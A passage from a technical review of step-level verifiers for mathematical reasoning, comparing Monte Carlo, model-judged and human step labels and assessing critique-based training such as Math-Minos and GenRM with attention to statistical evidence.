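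"Let's Verify Step by Step" attributes much of the advantage of step labels to hard problems, where the outcome label is usually "incorrect" and so provides little information. In PRM800K, only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, but 73% of the labeled steps are correct. The 14% is low because the team deliberately gave labelers mostly wrong solutions that its current process reward model had rated highly. In the small-scale experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. Uninformative labels can therefore be partly remedied by choosing more informative solutions to label.

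### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

The best counts of false-positive solutions come from ProcessBench (Zheng et al.), in which experts checked solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models.

| Problem set | Level | Solutions with a correct answer | Share with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
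| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

Almost all the errors are flawed solutions labeled correct because their final answer is right. The experts found no fault in a solution with a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of cases. An outcome label of 0 therefore almost always means the reasoning is flawed, but on the hardest problems, solutions labeled 1 have sound reasoning only about half the time, even though their final answers are correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The error rate rose with difficulty in every model tested, so that pattern is more likely to hold.

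In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same rise when they checked solutions by hand. Their definition of a false positive includes solutions that skip essential steps, even though every written statement in them may be true. Readers who object only to false statements would therefore find lower rates. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher false-positive rate on problems from the AIME, an American competition, than a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it skipped essential steps and made logical errors more often.

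Other false positives are closer to lucky guesses. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model assumes three values of an unknown function without justification and then gets the right answer. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) analyses human-annotated olympiad solutions and finds that logical fallacies and guessing make up most of the errors in flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses 680 solutions to sort such failures into types. A model proposed the categories, and human annotators could correct them. A step label gives a guess and an arithmetic slip the same 0, so only a richer form of feedback could record which type of error occurred.

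Drawing more solutions doesn't close the gap between accuracy measured by answer checking and accuracy measured by human checkers. The gap remained when Wang, Yang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among as many as 256 solutions. It was widest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of $N$ solutions has the right answer. With enough attempts, a policy will sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and rejection sampling then trains it on that reasoning.

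Verifiers trained on faulty labels reproduce their errors. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on the 259 false-positive solutions from Omni-MATH. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* located the first wrong step in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained on PRM800K. The two datasets also contain different solutions, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

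### How good the human labels are

PRM800K is the usual reference for human step labels, but its quality is less certain than one might expect of a reference. Before the main phase, Lightman and colleagues had each labeler mark 30 test questions and admitted only labelers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They kept inserting test questions afterwards and removed labelers whose work got worse.

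Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer from the threshold that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong. The threshold doesn't support that inference, because it was a minimum for admission, measured on a few dozen questions. It doesn't cap or estimate the error rate of the finished dataset, and it doesn't measure how often two labelers agreed.

The labels also have a third value, "neutral", which the paper defines in two ways. The main text reserves it for ambiguous steps, such as misleading ones or poor suggestions that are technically valid. The labelling instructions apply it to steps that are correct and reasonable but make no progress. The discrepancy matters little for choosing solutions, since the large PRM solved 78.2% of the test problems when the team treated neutral steps as good and 77.4% when it treated them as bad.

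ProcessBench gives a better idea of how often careful annotators agree. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, gave them reference solutions, and asked three of them to find the first error in each solution. If the three disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. Among the solutions it kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, compared with 66.7% of the flawed ones and 95.9% of the error-free ones from GSM8K.

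People therefore agree well that a simple solution is right, but much less on where a hard one first goes wrong. Some of the disagreement must come from the task itself. If step 3 makes an unjustified claim and step 4 draws a false result from it, either step could reasonably be called the first error. A written critique could explain that ambiguity, but an annotator who labels steps has to pick one.

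### Two ways for a Monte Carlo label to be wrong

A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if the completer repairs the mistake even once, as with step 2 of Tim's solution. A sound step can also get a 0. Suppose the problem is so hard that the completer finishes correctly from a sound step only one time in ten. All eight continuations then fail, giving the step a 0, with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the completer repairs a wrong step equally often, that step gets a 1 with probability 57%. The soft label averages 0.1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two steps either.

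Sampling more continuations makes false 0s rarer but false 1s more common. With 32 continuations, the sound step gets a false 0 only 3% of the time, but the wrong step gets a false 1 97% of the time. A stronger completer has a similar effect, because a model that is better at finishing solutions is usually also better at repairing them.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K and found that they agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer. Coin flips would agree with the human labels on 50%. Larger completers were no better. A general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%. Mistakes by the human labelers account for some of the disagreement, but they would have to be very common to account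 for most of it.

The labels also take a lot of compute to produce. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to use binary search to find the first wrong step, since training needs only that location. In a 16-step solution, this takes about four estimates instead of 16. But the search relies on continuations failing consistently once a step is wrong. If the completer repairs mistakes, the search can end up in the wrong half of the solution.

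### Monte Carlo, model-judged and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources, including a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each step directly. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 |
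|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge and one set of Monte Carlo labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point difference in average F1 between them comes from the labels. The human labels in PRM800K did best with the least data, but their lead is harder to interpret because the solutions were different too. They came from a version of GPT-4, and Lightman and colleagues had picked many of them for being convincing but wrong.

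The results vary with difficulty as expected from the arithmetic above. The completer can usually finish the solution from a sound step on GSM8K, where the Monte Carlo labels produced the best verifier. It often can't on Omni-MATH, so many sound steps will have received a 0. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels from the Qwen data accepted only 54.4% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels.

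The team would have reached a different conclusion from best-of-8 scores, which put Monte Carlo labels on the Qwen data first and human labels third. However, the four verifiers were within 1.6 points of each other, and simple voting beat them all with 66.2%. Best-of-8 rewards a verifier for predicting whether the final answer is correct, which is what Monte Carlo labels teach. Researchers who tuned their verifiers on best-of-N could easily have missed the fault. Four public PRMs had drifted towards judging answers instead of reasoning. They gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest step score on the last step, which usually states the answer.

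### Repairs that keep the yes or no

The Qwen team tried to fix the labels by keeping a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed for a step to count as correct. Results were best when one success was enough and worsened as the requirement rose, which suggests that labeling sound steps 0 hurt training more than labeling wrong steps 1.

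Zhang, Zheng and colleagues filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million, then trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The critic that helped label its data is ten times as large and scored 61.2. A verifier trained only on yes-or-no labels can thus outperform the critic that supplied some of them.

Xie and colleagues correct the labels instead of discarding them. A language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly revised the step in question. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This corrects the labels of wrong steps that the completer repaired, but not those of sound steps from which the completer failed. For those, they train a verifier on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs too much from the verifier's score with that score, and train again. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 to 44.3 with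 the first correction and to 57.4 with both. The second correction works only if the verifier's scores are right more often than the labels they replace. *SCAN* (2025) also treats Monte Carlo annotation as a problem of learning from noisy labels, and aims to reduce the computation it requires.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do without continuations for most steps. They measure how much step $s_i$ raises a model's log-probability of the correct answer $A$, and subtract the average rise for $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

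$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is the problem. Suppose that reading step 2 of Tim's solution lowers the probability of $34 from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises that of $42 from 0.2 to 0.7. With $42 as the only wrong answer, the step scores $\ln 0.2 - \ln 3.5$, or about −2.9. The team rescales these scores to lie between 0 and 1 and uses them as soft labels.

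The method took 84% less time than Monte Carlo estimation and generated 98% fewer tokens. ProcessBench F1 rose from 27.7 to 34.6, and to 36.8 in a version that kept the Monte Carlo label for the first step. Both terms of the formula are necessary, since a verifier trained only on the rise for the correct answer ranked wrong steps above right ones more often than not. The labels still depend on the final answer, so a lucky guess that points towards it could score well.

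A program can compute exact labels for planning problems, as the proof checker Lean does for formal proofs. Pisano and Navigli took puzzles and logistics tasks written in a formal planning language, sampled possible moves, and had a planner grade each one. An impossible move scores 0, a move that makes the goal unreachable 0.25, one that will need undoing 0.5, a legal detour 0.75 and an optimal move 1. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but scores 0.25 because the goal can no longer be reached. These grades are finer than yes-or-no labels and measure progress as well as correctness, but they contain no explanation.

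Training on about a million such steps helped less when the original labels were better. Adding the steps to the *Math-Shepherd* data raised ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.0, while adding them to PRM800K raised it from 60.6 to 62.9. Further training on them raised the Qwen team's verifier's score only from 73.5 to 73.6. The verifiers benefited more outside mathematics. On a benchmark that covers subjects such as biology and medicine, the PRM800K model's average F1 rose from 27.6 to 33.5.

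*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier without any labels. A language model reads a solution with a plus sign after each step before a proposed first error and a minus sign after the erroneous step. The probabilities it gives to those signs measure how plausible the proposal is. The team scores many solutions together, so that the marks on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones, and trains the verifier to choose the error locations with the highest joint score. The verifier had a higher F1 than the same model judging each solution separately on all four parts of ProcessBench, with 39.8 against 26.6 on Omni-MATH. On best-of-8 it scored 60.1%, against 60.0% for a verifier trained on PRM800K's labels, but eight other supervised verifiers also scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so that test barely distinguishes between them.

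The next table shows changes in average ProcessBench F1. Each row compares verifiers from one paper. Because the papers use different base models and data, only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Repair | Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels and noise-aware training (Xie and colleagues) | Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 57.4 |
| Likelihood-based labels (Lee and colleagues) | Monte Carlo labels | 27.7 | 34.6 |
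| Added planning problems (Pisano and Navigli) | *Math-Shepherd* labels | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| Added planning problems (Pisano and Navigli) | PRM800K labels | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Joint scoring without labels (Gadetsky and colleagues) | Same model as a judge | 37.2 | 48.4 |

Labels that take little effort to produce still have limits. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over a supervised PRM on ProcessBench, but a verifier trained on pseudo-labels did very badly in the same comparison. The Qwen team's verifier, trained on many more step labels, had the best overall score.

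Two of the most effective repairs, consensus filtering and the check for revised steps, rely on a language model that reads the reasoning. The verifier then trains only on the resulting verdicts, without explanations. Critiques are worth producing only if they improve on labels of this kind. Outperforming a verifier trained on raw Monte Carlo labels, which has an F1 of around 30, is much easier than outperforming one that scores 73.5.

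## Training comparisons where critiques teach a verifier that outputs only a score

Most verifiers trained on critiques also write a critique before each verdict, so when one beats a verifier that outputs only a score, it is hard to tell whether the training or the extra computation is responsible. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem with Math-Minos (released in 2024 and published at the ACL conference in July 2025), which trains a verifier on 30,000 critiques and then on yes-or-no labels. The resulting verifier has the same design as the score-only verifier it is compared with and takes the same computation to run, so any advantage must come from the training.

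### Writing the critiques

Human critiques would have cost too much, so the team used GPT-4-turbo. They first tested whether GPT-4 could judge solutions unaided, using 500 labelled solutions from *Math-Shepherd* and PRM800K. It judged 85.1% of steps correctly on GSM8K but only 59.7% on MATH, so critiques based on its judgements would have been wrong about two in five MATH steps. It judged whole solutions correctly 95.1% of the time on GSM8K and 62.0% on MATH.

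The team therefore gave GPT-4 the label for each step. In label-aware critique writing, the prompt contains the problem and the solution, with "True" or "False" after each step, and GPT-4 only has to explain each label. The verifier later trains on these critiques without seeing the labels in its input, so it must find the errors itself. A reference solution might have helped GPT-4 less. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that language models struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's work even when given the correct solution.

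One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the limits of the method. James spends $2,000 making a movie. Each DVD costs $6 to make and sells for 2.5 times that, and he sells 500 a day, five days a week. The task is to find his profit over 20 weeks. The solution under review gives a price of $15 per DVD, miscalculates 500 × 15 as 750 per week, and reaches a total of $15,000. Without labels, GPT-4 approved every step. When told that steps 2 and 3 were wrong, it wrote that step 2 ignores the number of days in the week.

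That is true, but 500 × 15 is 7,500, and the critique doesn't mention the arithmetic error. It also marks step 1 as correct, as the label required, although $15 is the price of a DVD, not the profit. A verifier trained on this critique would learn something true about the solution but miss two of its faults.

Four graduate students checked samples of the data and found that the Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* were right for 224 of 250 GSM8K steps and 189 of 250 MATH steps. They then compared GPT-4's critiques with the labels it had received, and the two agreed on 670 of 742 steps. The students attributed 30 of the 72 disagreements to hallucination by GPT-4 and 32 to wrong labels that GPT-4 had correctly rejected.

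GPT-4 probably accepted many other wrong labels, because a model that has to explain why a correct step is wrong will tend to invent a fault. If the labels in this sample were wrong as often as the audited ones from *Math-Shepherd*, about 130 of the 742 were wrong, and GPT-4 overruled only 32. The real number of wrong labels is likely lower, because some of the solutions came from PRM800K and had human labels.

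The students also judged the explanations and considered about 85% of them reasonable and correct. The others misjudged the step, missed its error or gave an unrelated reason. The sampled solutions had about seven steps each, so if bad explanations were spread randomly, about 30% of critiques would have none. Bad explanations probably cluster in hard solutions, which would make that share higher. The team made few changes after this review, so the verifier trained on the critiques largely as GPT-4 wrote them.

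### Two-stage training

Both the policy and the verifiers start from MetaMath-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions. In the first stage, the verifier learns to write the 30,000 critiques by ordinary next-token prediction. In the second, it trains on 440,000 labelled solutions to output a score, using the usual ORM or PRM loss. These solutions are the 30,000 from the first stage and 410,000 others from *Math-Shepherd*. The baseline skips the first stage and trains on 440,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions.

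Learning to write critiques may improve a verifier that outputs only a score because the two tasks share internal computation. To predict a comment about the number of days in James's week, the network must extract information about the days while it reads the solution, and it can use that information when it scores. The transfer is limited, though, because a verifier that scores in a single pass can't work things out sentence by sentence, as a model writing a critique can.

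The second stage provides the score that best-of-N and reinforcement learning need, and it uses far more data than the first. At a batch size of 256, one pass takes about 117 updates on the critiques and about 860 on the labels.

### Gains in choosing solutions and in reinforcement learning

The first four rows of the table give best-of-256 accuracy. "With voting" means the verifier's scores weight the vote. The last row gives the policy's own accuracy after reinforcement learning with PPO, using the ORM as the reward.

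| Use of the verifier | GSM8K, labels only | GSM8K, critiques first | MATH500, labels only | MATH500, critiques first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | 86.2% | 87.3% | 35.9% | 37.4% |
| PRM | 87.1% | 87.6% | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| ORM with voting | 86.6% | 88.2% | 37.6% | 38.3% |
| PRM with voting | 86.8% | 87.8% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| ORM as PPO reward | 81.8% | 83.6% | 31.3% | 32.8% |

Voting with no verifier reached 84.1% on GSM8K and 34.6% on MATH. The policy scored 77.9% and 28.6% before reinforcement learning. The critiques increased PPO's gain from 3.9 to 5.7 points on GSM8K and from 2.7 to 4.2 points on MATH.

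Critiques helped in every row, and they generally helped the ORM more than the PRM. Gao and colleagues suggest that the ORM benefits more because its labels are sparser. On GSM8K, the PRM gained 0.5 points without voting and 1.0 with it. The paper's text gives the gain as 0.7 points, which compares the plain PRM without voting (87.1%) to the Math-Minos PRM with voting (87.8%).

The team didn't use the Math-Minos PRM in reinforcement learning, because no open-source program for step-by-step PPO was available. This leaves out an important comparison, since step-by-step PPO with the plain *Math-Shepherd* PRM had already brought the same starting policy to 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, slightly above the results with the critique-trained ORM. Step rewards without explanations were therefore at least as useful to this policy as better scores for whole solutions.

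### How much of this could be chance

On the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the ORM's gain of 1.1 points is about 15 problems. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, so a gap this size would often arise by chance. On the 500 MATH problems, the standard error is about 3 points and the gain is half that. The PPO gains are 1.2 standard errors on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH.

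On MATH, the paper's percentages by difficulty level work out to 179 problems solved with the plain ORM and 187 with Math-Minos. (The 35.9% in the main results can't come from a single run on 500 problems, because it would mean solving 179.5 of them.) Of the eight extra problems, four are at level 4 and one is at level 5, the hardest. Five more problems out of about 260 at those levels are far too few to support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that critiques help significantly on difficult problems.

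These standard errors overstate the noise in one respect. Both verifiers faced the same problems, so the ones that both solved or both missed add no noise to the comparison. The strength of the evidence depends on how the other problems split. A net gain of eight MATH problems would probably be real if Math-Minos gained ten and lost two, but could easily be luck if it gained 30 and lost 22. The paper reports neither these counts nor results from repeated training runs.

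The direction of the results is more reassuring than their size. The published version adds two tests, and critiques helped in both.

| Policy and verifier | GSM8K, labels only | GSM8K, critiques first | MATH500, labels only | MATH500, critiques first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B policy, Mistral-based ORM | 73.2% | 75.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B as both | 88.9% | 90.2% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

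All 14 comparisons in the two tables favour critiques, but they are weaker evidence than 14 independent comparisons would be, because they share test problems and come from only three pairs of trained verifiers: the Mistral ORMs, the Mistral PRMs and the Qwen ORMs. If one of the Mistral ORMs happened to train unusually well or badly, eight of the 14 results would shift together.

The team tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and both base models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper's limitations section says they tested only a 7-billion-parameter model, but the Qwen experiment contradicts this. Newer models may need critiques less. Fan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter verifier, which writes out its reasoning, learned to locate errors well from 3,200 outcome labels alone.

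### Testing the verifier directly

A test that doesn't use best-of-N gives better statistical evidence. The team sampled 20,000 solutions to the GSM8K test problems and measured how often each verifier correctly judged whether the final answer was right. The plain ORM was correct 85.9% of the time and Math-Minos 88.1%, so Math-Minos made about a sixth fewer errors.

The 20,000 solutions aren't independent, because there are about 15 to each problem. This gap would be more than six standard errors if they were independent, and 1.7 if the verifier's judgements on each problem were all right or all wrong together. The true figure is somewhere between, and both verifiers judged the same solutions, so the improvement on GSM8K is probably real. A trained verifier a tenth the size of Qwen2-72B-Instruct also did better than that model, which reached 84.1% when prompted to judge the same solutions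 and 86.3% when the prompt included four contrasting examples.

Math-Minos also learned faster. In the second stage it overtook the baseline after about 120 updates of 512 solutions each, or roughly 60,000 labels. The full 440,000 labels are about seven times as many, which is how Gao and colleagues get the "over 700% data efficiency improvement" in their abstract. Elsewhere they call it a 700% reduction in data, which is impossible; the reduction is about 86%. In the earlier version of the paper, they describe the same curve but do not claim a 700% improvement.

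The calculation leaves out the critiques used in the first stage. Counting each one as an example brings the total to 90,000 and the ratio down to about five. Even this ratio overstates the savings, because every critique required step labels and a GPT-4 explanation of each step. The result also comes from a single pair of learning curves on one dataset. It is good evidence that training on critiques first gives the verifier a better starting point, but a poor estimate of how much data critiques save. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy rose with the number of critiques in the first stage.

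### Which errors the verifier catches

The team also compared the two PRMs on individual steps. They took 2,500 *Math-Shepherd* solutions for each of GSM8K and MATH and had GPT-4 sort the wrong steps by cause.

| Type of step | Plain PRM | Math-Minos PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.4% | 87.9% | 1.5 |
| Calculation error | 90.6% | 91.9% | 1.3 |
| Error carried over from an earlier step | 89.1% | 91.2% | 2.1 |
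| Logical error | 77.9% | 82.4% | 4.5 |
| Irrelevant step | 67.1% | 75.9% | 8.8 |
| Other error | 81.6% | 83.4% | 1.8 |
| All steps | 86.2% | 88.1% | 1.9 |

We would expect this pattern if explanations mattered. A verifier can easily learn to recognise wrong sums from labels alone, and the plain PRM already caught nine in ten. The critiques helped most with irrelevant and illogical steps, which are harder to recognise without an explanation of what is wrong. Logical errors also greatly outnumber calculation errors on MATH, while the two are about equally common on GSM8K.

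The baseline trained on all 440,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions, so the test probably includes solutions that both verifiers had already seen. Errors in the labels are a more serious problem. According to the graduate students' audit, a perfect judge would agree with the *Math-Shepherd* labels on about 83% of steps. The verifiers agree with them on 86.2% and 88.1%, so both have apparently learned some of the labels' mistakes. Part of the gain between the two could come from learning those mistakes better.

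The test on false-positive solutions is open to a similar doubt. The team collected 600 of these solutions from the training data. The plain ORM rejected 74% of them and gave them an average score of 0.234, while Math-Minos rejected 92% and gave them an average score of 0.105. Taken at face value, this is the largest effect in the paper, and it occurs on the solutions that outcome labels get wrong.

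The test has three weaknesses:

- Its solutions come from the training set, so a good score might partly reflect memory.
- It has no matching figure for sound solutions. A verifier that had merely become stricter would also reject more flawed ones. The step-level results offer some reassurance, since the Math-Minos PRM became slightly better at accepting correct steps, but they concern a different verifier.
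- Step labels decided which solutions counted as flawed, and at least the GSM8K ones must be Monte Carlo labels, because PRM800K covers only MATH. Some of the steps labelled 0 will be sound but hard to continue from, since the solution itself continued from them and reached the right answer.

The plain ORM's result is also strange. Its outcome labels for these 600 solutions were "True", so training on them should have pushed its scores towards 1, but the scores averaged 0.234. The paper doesn't explain this.

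In many of these cases, GPT-4's critique contradicted the "True" label. Gao and colleagues believe the verifier improved because these critiques taught it to spot false positives. If so, the critiques helped here by correcting bad labels, and changing those labels from 1 to 0 might have done the same without any explanation.

### Ruling out other causes

Several control experiments replaced or removed the critiques. The table gives best-of-256 accuracy for ORMs that had different material in the first stage.

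| First-stage material | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4 critiques, written with labels | 87.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-72B critiques, written with labels | 87.5% | 36.8% |
| Mistral-7B critiques, written with labels | 85.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4 critiques, written without labels | 85.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4 worked solutions | 85.8% | 36.2% |

The last row tests whether any text from GPT-4 would have helped. The team used the same number of GPT-4 tokens for worked solutions to new problems and trained the verifier on those first. The verifier gained almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't come simply from imitating a stronger model. This result has limited generality because MetaMath-Mistral had already trained on a great many worked solutions, so more of them could add little. A base model with less mathematical training might have gained more.

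Critiques that GPT-4 wrote without labels didn't help either. Best-of-256 accuracy was slightly below the plain ORM's, and accuracy on the 20,000 solutions rose only from 85.9% to 86.2%. Evidently, the judgements in the critiques have to be mostly right, not just plausible, for the critiques to help.

The paper exaggerates this contrast. Where it compares critiques written with and without labels, it lists Math-Minos at 88.2% and the plain ORM at 86.2%, but only the Math-Minos figure includes voting. The experiment that removes one training stage at a time has the same mismatch. The gain from critiques is 1.1 points when neither score includes voting and 1.6 when both do, instead of 2.0.

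Without the second stage, the verifier writes a critique and ends with "True" or "False". These verdicts can't rank solutions, so the team took a vote among the solutions marked "True". This reached 84.7%, barely above plain voting at 84.1%. On the 20,000 solutions, the verifier's accuracy was 82.8%, below the plain ORM's. The team noticed that the verifier sometimes marked a step as wrong but still approved the whole solution. It was also trained on only 30,000 solutions, compared with 440,000 for the other verifiers, so the result is weak evidence against verifiers that write critiques.

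### Explanations, locations or better labels

These controls make it likely that good critiques help, but they don't establish that the explanations are responsible. A critique also identifies which steps are wrong, and the plain ORM was trained without that information. An ORM trained first on critiques did about as well as a plain PRM, with 87.3% against 87.1% on GSM8K and 37.4% against 36.7% on MATH. Much of the ORM's gain could therefore come from information about where errors occur, which step labels provide without explanations.

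The PRM comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the explanations, because both PRMs had step labels throughout. The gain in this comparison is 0.5 points on GSM8K, or about seven problems, and 1.1 points on MATH, or about six problems.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. Some of the 30,000 critiques (the paper doesn't give the proportion) cover solutions from PRM800K, whose step labels came from people, while the baseline trained only on *Math-Shepherd*'s Monte Carlo labels. The Qwen team's comparison showed that human labels are considerably better on hard problems, so part of Math-Minos's advantage may come from better labels on a small share of its data.

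The strongest evidence that the explanations matter comes from changing which model writes the critiques. GPT-4, Qwen2-72B and Mistral-7B all received the step labels, so they had the same information about where the errors were. Critiques from the two large models raised accuracy, while those from Mistral-7B lowered it below the plain ORM's. The difference must come from the quality of the text, unless Mistral-7B often failed to repeat the labels it was given. The gap between GPT-4 and Mistral-7B is 1.9 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH, or about 1.4 and 1.0 standard errors. Bad explanations seem to lower accuracy, but this comparison doesn't show that good explanations are better than none.

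One more control, a verifier trained in the first stage on the same 30,000 solutions with only "True" or "False" for each step as the target text, would have settled much of this. It would get the PRM800K labels, the error locations and the practice in judging solutions, but not the explanations. If it matched Math-Minos, the explanations would be unnecessary.

### Later relatives of the design

No later study appears to have repeated the Math-Minos design, in which critiques are used in training but the finished verifier outputs only a score. The most similar is *MM-RLHF* (2025), which trains a reward model for systems that handle images as well as text. It trains the model to write critiques and to score at the same time, by adding a loss for each. In use, however, the model still writes a critique, which its scoring component takes as input, and this requires the extra computation that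 Math-Minos avoids.

*MM-RLHF* reports no significant improvement from training on short human notes about why a response deserved its score, so the team expanded the notes into fuller explanations before training on them. A brief note can be accurate and still teach little, perhaps because it leaves out the steps that lead from the response to the judgement.

Two other recent papers depart further from the original design. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the model still produces a score, but it first generates its own reasoning and bases the score on that. The method needs no supplied critiques. It treats the reasoning as a hidden variable and trains the reasoning generator and the scorer together to make the known label more probable. *EnGRICH* (2026) does use human critiques, but extracts general criteria from them and applies those to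 a larger dataset that has only outcome labels. Its reward model writes critiques when in use. Neither paper tests whether explanations improve a verifier that has to judge in a single pass, which is the question Math-Minos raised.

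## Training comparisons where the verifier writes a critique before judging

Unlike Math-Minos, most verifiers trained on critiques also write a critique before each verdict. They often outperform label-trained verifiers by more than Math-Minos did, but some or all of that improvement may come from the extra computation used to write the critique rather than from the training.

### Turning critiques into a score

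GenRM, the generative verifier that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, scores a solution by averaging the probability of "Yes" over $K$ sampled critiques:

$$r(x,s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, s, v^{(k)}), \qquad v^{(k)} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s$ the solution and $v^{(k)}$ the $k$-th critique.

Suppose GenRM writes four critiques of Tim's $42 solution. Three take the word "each" into account and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. The fourth omits it and gives 0.96. The average is 0.25, low enough for a correct solution to outrank this one. Picking one of these critiques at random would give a one-in-four chance of a 0.96 score. Averaging helps only if the mistakes vary. If the verifier overlooks "each" every time, averaging 32 critiques won't correct the score.

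In another of the paper's examples, Carol spends 90 minutes of her 7.5 working hours editing a song, and the problem is to find the percentage. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%, but the right answer is 20%. A scoring verifier gave this solution 0.84, while GenRM gave it 0.25 on average. In a harder example, from MATH, the solution simplifies the equation of a line incorrectly. The scoring verifier gave it 0.83, and GenRM's average fell only to 0.44, so many of the critiques must have missed the error or led to uncertain verdicts.

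### GenRM against a scoring verifier

Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, using solutions and critiques written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model. A version of GenRM that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as a scoring verifier, or slightly better, which is expected because the two designs have nearly the same loss. The version that wrote critiques first did better than both, so the gain came from the critique and not from giving the verdict as text.

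The paper's headline figures make this gain look larger than it is, because they compare the solution GenRM chose from many with a single sampled solution. By that comparison, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, but a scoring verifier would have achieved much of the same improvement. The paper's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, show the difference between the two verifiers, both of which had trained only on grade-school problems.

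| MMLU subject | One solution | Scoring verifier | GenRM with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The critiques add between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The gains are larger in the harder subjects, but the last two tests have only 100 questions each, so GenRM leads by three or four questions on each.

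On MATH, GenRM matched the scoring verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five per problem. But it wrote 32 critiques of each solution, about 160 per problem. On college mathematics, GenRM beat the scoring verifier with only one critique per solution.

Zhang and colleagues also trained GenRM to write correct solutions, by adding a second term to its loss, and this made it a better verifier. Both versions of GenRM had this training but the scoring verifier did not, so comparing the two versions gives better evidence about critiques than comparing GenRM with the scoring verifier.

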